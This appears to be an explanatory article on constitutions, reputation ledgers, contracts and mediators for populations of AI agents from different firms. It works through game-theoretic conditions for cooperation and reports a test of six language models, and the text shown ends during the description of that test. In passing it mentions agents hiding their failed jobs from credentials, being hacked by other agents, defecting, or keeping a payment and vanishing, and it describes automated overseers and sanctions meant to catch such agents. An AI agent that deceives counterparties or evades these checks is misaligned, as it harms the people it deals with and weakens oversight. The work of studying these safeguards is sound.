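# Constitutions and Public Reputation Ledgers for Populations of AI Agents

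## What are institutions for AI agents, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools, make payments or deal with other agents. Agents that trade and share work often come from different companies and serve different people. Institutions for such agents are shared rules, together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. Most proposals combine a constitution, a written set of rules that binds every agent in a population, with a reputation ledger, a record of agents' past conduct that other agents can check before dealing with them. Together, these are meant to let agents that have not dealt with each other before do business safely.

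Suppose a furniture importer's purchasing agent must pay a supplier abroad. It cannot send foreign transfers itself, so it searches a directory and finds a payment agent, built by a different firm, that can. The two agents have never dealt with each other and may never do so again. To make the payment, the purchasing agent has to hand over $40,000 and the supplier's bank details. What would make it reasonable to do that?

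The purchasing agent learns little from the payment agent's promise, because a dishonest agent would make the same one. Knowing which language model the payment agent runs on helps only somewhat, because a fault in the model is just one reason an agent might break rules or do damage. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists seven such reasons, including malicious requests from the user and hacking by other agents. The paper suggests that agents carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a reader can check for tampering. A marketplace where the payment agent has worked would sign a statement about its completed jobs. The payment agent would keep the statement and show it to the purchasing agent, which would check the signature and accept the contents only if it trusted the marketplace.

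That helps, because a marketplace is easier to know than each of the agents that use it. But the payment agent holds its own credentials, so it could show the ninety jobs that went well and omit the ten that did not. The importer would want a record that the payment agent does not control, an agreed definition of a failed job, and a penalty when a job fails.

The importer is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The payment agent has a different principal. The unpleasant consequence is a sanction, a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a bad entry in the ledger or exclusion from the market. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses "institution" more widely, for any system of beliefs, norms or rules that sets the terms on which a group interacts, including unwritten customs. On either definition,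 an institution is outside the individual. The payment agent's reputation, for example, is not in its code. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's training unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* counts reputation systems, norms and punishment as infrastructure.

### Two meanings of "constitution"

AI companies already use the word "constitution" in a different sense, for a document that shapes one model's character and conduct during training. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a public version, for which the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic recruited a demographically representative group of one thousand people to draft principles of behaviour on an online platform. The partners then fine-tuned a language model on those principles.

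Such a document applies only to the models that a developer trains on it, however many people draft it. The purchasing agent may run on a model with one constitution and the payment agent on a model with another, or with none, and neither text gives the importer a claim against the other side. A constitution for a population applies to any agent that enters the market or network it governs, whatever model the agent runs on.

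*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses "constitutional" in yet another way, for a written prohibition that the experimenter puts in the agents' instructions with no means of enforcement. The paper contrasts this with a public list of permitted states, sanctions and ways to regain good standing, which a separate program enforces. The enforced list is closer to what a constitution for a population would have to be.

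### The social dilemma

The importer's problem would remain even if both agents were competent and neither meant the other harm. It is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents. In the hiring case, the payment agent cooperates by running the slow checks that a safe transfer needs, and the purchasing agent cooperates by releasing the full fee. Defecting means skipping the checks or holding back part of the fee. Each agent must choose before seeing what the other has done.

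| | Payment agent cooperates | Payment agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

The first number in each pair is the purchasing agent's payoff. If the payment agent cooperates, the purchasing agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the payment agent defects, the purchasing agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better by one unit whatever the other agent does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The payment agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and end at (1, 1), although they could have reached (2, 2) by cooperating. In each case, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models consistently defect when they play such games only once,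 as the theory predicts.

A purchase in which one side has to go first looks more like the Trust Game, from the same set of tests. An investor and a partner each get 10 if the investor puts money in and the partner shares the returns. The partner does better by keeping everything, which gives the partner 20 and the investor 0. An investor who expects this does not invest, and each side gets 4.

Talking does not help much. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players of a prisoner's dilemma already know everything relevant about the game, so better communication doesn't change their incentive to defect. A conditional commitment would change it. If the payment agent could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the purchasing agent does, the outcomes (0, 3) and (3, 0) would no longer be possible. The purchasing agent would then cooperate, because it would get 2 for cooperating and 1 for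 defecting.

A sanction changes the payoffs instead. If every defector pays a fine of more than 1 unit, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both remedies require something the two agents don't have on their own, either a way to make the promise binding or someone to collect the fine.

### Why well-behaved models may not be enough

One natural reply is that developers should simply build better agents. If every model cooperated by disposition, nobody would need to collect fines.

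The difficulty lies partly in what good behaviour means for an agent with a principal. The payoffs in the table belong to the importer and the payment firm, and an agent that serves only its principal will notice that defection has the higher payoff. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) gives a gentler case, in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, each for its own user. Neither assistant is doing anything wrong, and making each more faithful to its user will not settle who gets the room. ARIA (2026), a British public research funder, describes a hopeful future in which agents faithfully represent people, each agent with its own private information and objectives. Even in that future, the agents would be loyal to different people, whose interests can conflict.

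Developers could train agents to be fair to everyone, even when this leaves their principals somewhat worse off. Tewolde and colleagues object that this relies on ethically minded users and providers. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against one that defects, and a principal who keeps getting 0 can change the agent's instructions or buy a different agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that careful agents may lose business to careless ones if rigorous checks add computing costs and delay. They do not measure this effect. It would be weaker if buyers could recognise careful agents and paid more for them, but recognising them requires some kind of certificate or record.

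A company can manage this problem among its own agents because it can set their goals and rewrite them when they clash. No one has that control over agents from different companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes in its course that designing incentives from the top requires a party with enough control over the agents' environment to set the rules. Such a party may not exist, or it may not want to promote cooperation.

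Training individual models still matters, because any set of rules would be hard to enforce on a population of agents that habitually cheat. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself requires each agent to be aligned, resistant to attack and open to interruption before it enters a market.

### What the proposals ask for

The idea of setting rules for software agents is older than language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace it to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995 and to the electronic institutions of the following decade. Dafoe and colleagues revived it for machine learning in a 2020 research agenda, written before the present generation of agents existed. The agenda divides the capabilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For institutions, they called for algorithms that could predict which norms would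 serve a group well, and for work on letting AI systems design institutions to meet goals that people set.

In their account of reputation, which is still the basic one, a good name is an asset that an agent can put up as collateral. This gives the agent a reason to behave well even towards someone it will never meet again. They also describe how an informal rule can become a formal one. For example, users of a file-sharing network may start by refusing to share with people who never share, and the network's designers can later build this rule into the software by slowing the service of free riders.

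*Virtual Agent Economies*, from September 2025, comes closer to a plan. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, an economy of agents will arise by accident and mix freely with the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to the human economy, much as automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" in share prices in 2010. They want people to design the agent economy deliberately. Each agent would have a lasting identifier that it could use across platforms, with its credentials attached. Tamper-proof ledgers would record all agents' actions, and regulators could revoke credentials and expel offenders. Since agents act faster than people can watch, automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, and automated adjudicators could freeze an account or a transaction while gathering evidence. Human experts would handle novel or high-stakes cases.

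In December 2025, four of the same researchers and a new colleague published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which addresses a larger worry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, but most safety methods assume a single powerful system. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose stricter controls, and the importer's payment shows how they would fit together.

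The payment agent would need a cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity, before it could enter the market. Any agent it created would need one too. Because large payments are risky, it would also have to place a bond in escrow, which it would forfeit for proven misconduct. A smart contract, a program that automatically carries out an agreement, would hold back the fee until the job passed inspection. If the inspection required judgement, an AI judge would decide whether the job passed. Every step would be recorded in an append-only ledger, whose entries are mathematically chained together so that later tampering can be detected. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the bond would go to the importer or an insurance pool, and the market could revoke the agent's credentials.

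In principle, this answers the importer's question fairly well, but it assumes a market in which someone controls entry. In their earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues say such a market will not come about by default. They argue that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is, and that people can change its openness only by solving a collective action problem. Setting up the institution may therefore be a social dilemma in its own right, since a developer might want common rules to exist and still prefer to keep its own agents outside them. There is as yet little evidence on whether the full scheme would work. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed, and that they are meant more for a future network than for the present one.

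### How rules and records depend on each other

Suppose a payments market's constitution requires agents to verify an account before sending money to it. The rule affects a selfish agent's choices only if breaking it carries a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 1 unit was enough, assuming the market catches every defector. If it catches only a fraction *p* of them, the expected fine is *p* times the nominal one, so the nominal fine has to exceed 1/*p*. A market that detects one defection in five would need a fine of more than 5 units, in a game where the most anyone can win is 3. Better records raise *p*, so modest fines are enough. They also make exclusion possible, because a market can exclude only agents it can identify.

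A ledger is also hard to interpret without rules. For example, an entry might read "transfer completed after four days". Whether this is misconduct depends on what the agent promised and what the market requires. If two marketplaces apply different standards, a buyer cannot compare their entries. Someone also has to decide whether the entry is true, and on what evidence.

Several designs build in this dependence. In *AgentCity* (2026), a governance layer produces reputation by monitoring agents, verifying their work and ruling on disputes. An economic layer uses the reputation record to set fees and rewards and to decide who may take part, but never changes it, so agents cannot buy or sell reputation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents its system, NetX, as the social infrastructure that gives an agent's reputation meaning, and expressly not as a marketplace for reputation.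 In *Governance by Design* (2026), sanctions become more severe in steps and affect an agent's standing as a member. That standing is attached to an identity provided by ERC-8004, a blockchain standard.

Tying the two together also means that an agent pays higher fees and loses access to work even if the rule is bad or the entry is false. In *AgentCity*, an agent loses reputation faster as it nears the threshold for exclusion, so an early error could get an honest agent excluded from the market.

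## When do reputation and commitment make cooperation rational?

An agent that serves only its principal will cooperate if defecting would damage its reputation and lose the principal more later than it gains now, or if a binding commitment changes the payoffs now. Game theorists have worked out exact conditions for both, and those for reputation come mostly from one very simple game.

### The donation game

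In a donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. For example, a payment agent might be able to spend 1 unit on checks that save its customer 3, so *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If they play only once, the payment agent is better off refusing. The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section amounts to two donation games played at once, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. In a single donation game only one player has a choice, which keeps the arithmetic short.

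Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a version with many rounds. In each round the agents pair off at random, one as donor and one as recipient, and every agent switches role for the next round. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never return its donor's help. Helping can benefit the donor only through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who are known to have helped others. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. A low γ fits an agent whose owner will soon retire it, or a market that may close.

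Suppose that everyone sees every act and that all agents follow a harsh rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger: help as long as nobody has ever refused, and refuse for ever once anybody has. An agent that is now the donor and helps will pay *c* now, receive *b* in the next round, pay *c* in the round after that, and so on. Its total payoff is

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²).

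If the agent refuses, it loses nothing now and gains nothing afterwards, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the discounted benefit the agent expects next round, γ*b*, is at least as large as what it gives up now, *c*. This is equivalent to γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and γ = 0.9, helping is worth 1.7/0.19, or about 8.9, compared with 0 for refusing. The agent would keep helping until γ fell below one third. At γ = 0.3, it would lose about 0.1 by helping, so a purely selfish agent would stop.

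### Where the argument breaks down

The result depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. Suppose all agents know that round 10 is the last. The donor in round 10 has no later rounds in which to benefit from a good reputation, so it refuses to help. The donor in round 9 can see that nobody will help in round 10 whatever it does now, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if every act is public. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It is subgame-perfect if this holds at every point in the game, including after somebody has broken the rules. The argument applies to a pilot project of exactly ten jobs but not to an open-ended market.

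Cooperation also fails if only the donor and the recipient see the act. Let *V* be the donor's expected payoff from the next round onward. Helping gives −*c* + γ*V* and refusing gives γ*V*, because the agents the donor meets later do not know what it did. Refusing is better by *c*, however large *b* and γ are. The proof assumes that third parties react only to public information, so a recipient who is refused help does not treat other agents differently as a result.

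A public message from the recipient can replace public observation. Zhu and colleagues find that cooperation is again possible at γ ≥ *c*/*b* if recipients truthfully report what donors did. The recipient has no incentive to lie or to tell the truth, because it will never meet the donor again and its own treatment depends on its own record. A small bribe would therefore be enough to make it lie, and the slight effort of writing a report would be enough to make it stay silent.

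Even a perfect public record doesn't guarantee cooperation. If every donor refuses regardless of the record, a single agent that helps loses *c* and gains nothing from its good reputation, so it should refuse too. Zhu and colleagues note that universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium in their game with public reports. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, reach the same conclusion in a different model, where roles are random and agents judge each other as either good or bad.

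### Image scoring and its flaw

The simplest kind of record is an image score, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). An agent's score depends only on its own past acts, going up when it helps and down when it refuses. Donors help recipients with good scores.

In a large population, a donor will often know nothing about the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the chance of knowing the recipient's record, *q*, to exceed *c*/*b*. The payoffs in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) show why. Two cooperators who help each other get *b* − *c* each. If cooperators help everyone except known defectors, a defector gets *b* only when the cooperator fails to recognise it, or (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Cooperating is better if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

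Suppose helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3. A cooperator among cooperators then gets 2 points. If donors know a defector's record half the time, and refuse to help when they do, the defector gets 1.5 and does worse than a cooperator. If they know it one time in five, the defector gets 2.4 and does better. A ledger that few agents consult has the same effect as one with most of its entries missing, because in both cases donors rarely know the record.

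Image scoring fails when a donor with a good score meets a recipient with a bad one. The rule tells the donor to refuse, but refusing lowers the donor's own score because image scoring ignores whom the donor refused. In the alternating game, refusing would save the donor 1 now but lose it a benefit worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the next round. A selfish donor will therefore help the defector. If all donors reason this way, defectors lose nothing, and the threat of refusal no longer sustains cooperation.

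No adjustment of the scores fully repairs this. Glynatsi and colleagues explain why with a general condition, which multiplies the long-run value of a good reputation by how much helping, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of having one. The donor should help if this product is larger than *c* and refuse if it is smaller. A useful norm needs the product to be larger than *c* when the recipient is good and smaller when the recipient is bad, but under image scoring it is the same in both cases. At best, the product can equal *c*. A rule called Generous Scoring achieves this by forgiving a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b* (two thirds, in the example), which leaves the donor indifferent between helping and refusing.

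Zhu and colleagues' proof for public reports has the same gap. In their proposed equilibrium, donors refuse any recipient with a reported defection, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. An honest donor that refuses a known cheat is therefore reported just as the cheat was, and would do better to help. The proof omits this case. Their conclusion still holds, but it needs a rule that treats refusing a known cheat differently from refusing anyone else.

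### Standing and the leading eight

Under a standing rule, refusing to help damages an agent's reputation only if the recipient was in good standing. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) divides such a norm into an "action rule" for what an agent should do, given its own reputation and its partner's, and an "assessment rule" for how the community judges what it did.

If the donor and recipient each have either a good or a bad reputation, a donor can be in four situations. A deterministic norm prescribes an action in each situation and a verdict on each of the eight possible acts (helping or refusing in each situation), which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched among norms of this kind in the 2000s and found eight, known as the "leading eight", that support almost complete cooperation when errors are rare and that no selfish deviation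 can undermine. They agree on most points, as the following table shows.

| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | What the donor should do | Standing after helping | Standing after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ | Norms differ |

Three of the verdicts can each go either way, which gives eight norms. The action in the last row follows from the verdicts, so it doesn't add to the count. The second row fixes a flaw in image scoring by letting a good agent refuse a bad one without losing its good standing. The third row lets an agent in bad standing recover by helping someone in good standing.

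Because of that third row, the grim trigger's permanent punishment is unnecessary. Under the norm called Simple Standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help a recipient with a good one. In the alternating game, a donor that does so saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round. It then becomes a donor again and regains its good reputation by helping. The condition for cooperation is γ*b* ≥ *c*, as under the grim trigger, but the punishment lasts one round and falls only on the agent that refused. If the next donor sees the record only with probability *q*, the condition becomes γ*qb* ≥ *c*. With γ = 0.9 and *b* three times *c*, *q* must be at least about 0.37.

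Glynatsi and colleagues report that when errors are rare, the leading eight norms are stable for any *b* greater than *c*, while a further sixteen are stable only if *b* is more than twice *c*. Under these sixteen, an agent in bad standing refuses to help even good recipients and still regains its good standing. It therefore saves *c* while it is being punished, so the punishment must be larger to offset that saving.

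Mistakes raise the bar. For Simple Standing, and for a stricter norm called Stern Judging that also condemns anyone who helps a bad recipient, the condition is

*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

Here μ is the chance that the community records the wrong verdict, μₑ the chance that a donor means to help and fails, and ε the chance that a refusal is mistaken for help. If all three are 10 per cent, *b* has to be at least 1.54 times *c*, which most worthwhile trades would satisfy. Wrong verdicts do the most harm, because they punish honest agents and clear dishonest ones. If the benefit is three times the cost and there are no other errors, cooperation stops being stable once a third of verdicts are wrong.

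All of these results assume that the whole population shares one opinion of each agent, which is hard to achieve without a shared record. An agent that refuses to help a cheat looks justified to observers who know about the cheating but selfish to those who don't, and those who don't may then refuse to help the honest agent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a public ledger over private memories or scattered reviews.

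It is unclear whether people follow the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as broadly consistent with them, but with mixed evidence on whether observers excuse a justified refusal. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which simple scoring, based only on a person's own acts, explains human choices better. Software agents could in principle apply a more complicated rule than people do, but they would need the necessary data.

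### The law merchant

An agent needs a lot of information to judge one refusal. It has to know the recipient's standing at the time, which depends on the recipient's earlier dealings and the standing of the agents it dealt with. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how hard such information is to get, using the example of the private judges who applied commercial law (the "law merchant") at the fairs of medieval Europe. It argues that reputation can keep traders honest even if any two of them seldom meet, provided that the others know how each has behaved. In a large community, it would be impractical for everyone to know this about everyone else. If a judge keeps records, a trader only has to ask about one person, shortly before dealing with them.

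If one trader cheats another, the victim can complain and the judge can award damages, but the judge has no police to collect them, so the cheat will pay only if a clean record is worth more to him than the money. Milgrom and colleagues list five things the system must get merchants to do: behave honestly, punish violators, find out how others have behaved, give evidence against violators, and pay the judgments against them. The system needs all five, though each can go against a merchant's immediate interest. For example, the judge's records are useful only if victims complain and traders consult the judge before trading.

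A made-up example shows how all five could be worthwhile. Two honest traders each get 2 from a deal, and two cheats each get 1. If only one trader cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the honest partner gets 0. Each deal counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Asking the judge about a partner costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5, and damages are 3. Only traders who asked before the deal may complain. Everyone cheats a partner who did not ask or who has unpaid damages. The example is easiest to work through from the end.

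- Paying damages: a trader in good standing earns 1.9 per deal after the judge's fee, and one with unpaid damages earns 1. The difference of 0.9 is worth 8.1 over all later deals, so a trader who owes 3 should pay.
- Giving evidence: the victim spends 0.5 and collects 3.
- Behaving honestly: a cheat takes 3 and then pays 3 in damages, which leaves nothing, while an honest trader gets 2.
- Asking the judge: a trader who saves the 0.1 cannot complain, so the partner will cheat. The most the trader can then get is 1.
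- Punishing violators: a partner with unpaid damages is going to cheat anyway. Cheating back gives 1, and dealing honestly gives 0. As under a standing rule, the judge does not count this against the trader.

With these numbers, the system would fail if asking the judge cost more than 1, because a clean record would then be worth less than trading without one. It would also fail if a complaint cost more than 3, because victims would stay silent. Raising the damages doesn't always help, because the judge can't take more from a trader than a clean record is worth to that trader. If damages were above 8.1, a cheat would rather leave them unpaid and keep trading in bad standing.

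Truth on the Market's review of the paper, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, gives the awkward case of a merchant who sells inferior goods and then leaves town. For the importer in the previous section, the equivalent is a payment agent that keeps the $40,000 and never trades again. A bond deposited in advance would cover some of that loss. An agent that could come back under a new name would have even less to fear from a bad record.

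Historians dispute the story. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the fairs of Champagne, the main centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. They found that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. The fairs were supposed to prove that private record-keeping can support long-distance trade without a state behind it. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs are no evidence for that, although the logic of the model does not depend on the history.

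### Mediators, contracts and programs that read each other

Reputation does little for the importer if the payment agent expects no further business. A commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, can work even in a single meeting, but the promise has to be conditional. If the purchasing agent binds itself to release the full fee whatever happens, the payment agent in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma still gets 3 for skipping the checks and 2 for running them, so it skips them. Tewolde and colleagues leave such one-sided commitments out of their list of mechanisms for that reason.

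A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their decision, and whose plan they all know in advance. For the two agents, the plan in Tewolde and colleagues' proof works as follows. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate.

| | Payment agent delegates | Payment agent cooperates | Payment agent defects |
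|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent delegates** | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

The purchasing agent never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and if the payment agent delegates, the purchasing agent gets 2 by delegating instead of 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore safe, unlike an ordinary offer to cooperate. But if the payment agent defects, the purchasing agent gets 1 either way and has no reason to prefer delegating, so two agents that expect each other to defect can both keep defecting.

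In these games, a contract changes the payoffs by adding an agreed payment between the players that depends on what each of them does. Suppose the two agents accept a contract under which a defector pays *t* to a cooperator.

| | Payment agent cooperates | Payment agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | (2, 2) | (*t*, 3 − *t*) |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | (3 − *t*, *t*) | (1, 1) |

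If the payment agent cooperates, the purchasing agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − *t* for defecting. If the payment agent defects, the purchasing agent gets *t* for cooperating and 1 for defecting. When *t* is greater than 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates defecting. At *t* = 1.5, for example, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1.5 instead of 1. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither has to pay. The contract works like the fine of more than 1 unit in the previous section, except that the money goes to the injured party. As with the fine, *t* has to be larger if some defections go unproved.

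Contracts can reward cooperation as well as deter defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which one player can produce 10 for the other by giving up 1 of its own. It has no reason to do so unless the other commits to paying it 5. With that commitment, each ends up with 5. They also note that in earlier work, separate promises of payment by each player did not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. They add that some designs rule out wasteful outcomes but can split the gains very unequally, and that payment cannot make up for some losses.

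In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each principal submits a program to play the game, and the programs can read each other's code. No mediator or payment is needed. If both principals submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 2. A principal who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the programs play only once.

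The test is so literal that two programs with identical behaviour will defect against each other if their code differs by a single space. A program could instead run the other program, but if both do this, each waits forever for the other. The simulations eventually stop if each program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. Neither approach suits language-model agents well. Their behaviour depends on the model, private instructions and whatever they have read so far, and a principal may not want to disclose the instructions to a trading partner. Even if the other side could see all of this, it would find it hard to predict what the agent will do.

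### Which equilibrium?

Tewolde and colleagues bring most of these mechanisms together in one theorem. It covers any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If another combination of choices would make every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, a mediator or contracts would let the players reach those better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If another round is likely enough, they can also do so through repeated play with the same partner or through reputation with changing partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and the better combination is mutual cooperation. Under a grim trigger, a defector there gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so a continuation probability of one half is enough.

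The reputation part of the proof uses a standing rule, which requires a full history. Agents must see their partner's past dealings, the dealings of those earlier partners, and so on without limit, because otherwise they cannot tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. If agents see only their partner's own past games, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium. As with image scoring, that equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came.

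The theorem establishes that good equilibria exist but doesn't exclude bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under every mechanism they study. This includes contracts, even though cooperation is dominant once a contract is in force, because the agents have to accept the contract first. If the payment agent is going to reject any contract, the purchasing agent's acceptance makes no difference, so both may as well reject and defect.

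Agents that want to cooperate still need to agree on a norm for judging each other's reputations. Suppose an agent in good standing helps one in bad standing. The helper keeps its good standing under the Simple Standing norm but loses it under Stern Judging. Either norm would support cooperation in a population that shared it. In a market where half the agents follow each norm, some will refuse to deal with partners whom the others consider blameless, and the others will see them as defectors.

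Game theory has no general way to predict which equilibrium a group of agents will reach. Tewolde and colleagues tested their mechanisms on language models and saw very different amounts of cooperation, although the theorem applies to the mechanisms in much the same way. A written constitution could help by announcing one norm before anyone trades, so that an agent entering the market doesn't have to guess how others will judge it. A selfish agent would change its behaviour in response only if it expected enough of the others to act on the norm.

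## Do language-model agents cooperate when given these mechanisms?

The mechanisms in the previous section all allow a cooperative equilibrium, but agents still have to find it and expect the others to find it too. Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models do this by running the same models on the same games under different mechanisms. Contracts and mediators produced a lot of cooperation, but reputation, which most of the proposed institutions rely on, produced little. Two other groups got far more cooperation from reputation, and their designs suggest some of what a ledger would have to provide.

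### One comparison of four mechanisms

The test used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through a problem in intermediate steps before answering) and one without.

The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the Trust Game, the Public Goods Game and the Traveller's Dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, three players each have 1 unit and choose whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players split it equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both earn 5 if they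 ask 5, but either could earn 6 by asking 4 instead. The same incentive to undercut at each lower price leads them down to 2. Tewolde and colleagues added a coordination game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice as long as the partner cooperates too.

Each agent was told to maximise its own points. The instructions did not name the games and used neutral labels for the moves. Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw the pair's last three rounds, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, an agent met a new partner every round. In one version it saw that partner's last three rounds, and in a fuller version it also saw the records of the partner's former partners, of their partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every agent drafted a proposal, and the agents then voted by approving as many drafts as they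 liked. They played under the winning draft, but each could still refuse the contract or choose not to delegate to the mediator.

The six models made more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that agents score 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The table puts their figures for each game on the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public Goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Mean | After selection |
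|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not run |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not run |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

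With no mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated often. It cooperated about half the time, except in the Public Goods Game, where it did so about one time in five. This earned it an average of −0.132, less than it would have got if everyone had defected.

Contracts did best overall, but they could be lopsided. A contract can move points from one player to another, so a single agent can score above 1. Both versions of Gemini did, scoring 1.055 with reasoning and 1.138 without. In the Public Goods Game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points under contracts, while Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied so much between the three repetitions that a few bad contracts may explain its low average.

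In the Public Goods Game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. The models did less well in the Trust Game, where Claude's contracts secured cooperation 83 per cent of the time and those of the other models between 50 and 67 per cent. Because the group adopted only one contract, one good proposal was often enough. Mediation also required agents to delegate to the winning mediator, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do. Tewolde and colleagues attribute mediation's lower average to this failure.

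The experiment also left out the main difficulty with contracts and mediators in real markets, because payments went through automatically, the mediator always followed its plan, and nobody disputed what anyone had done. The importer in the first section, by contrast, could collect nothing until it proved that the payment agent had skipped its checks.

### What happens when successful models spread

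The averages above give every model an equal share of the population. In a real market, principals would probably switch to the models that earned them most. Tewolde and colleagues imitated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. It starts with equal shares and repeats the following update 1,000 times:

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × average payoff against the current population).

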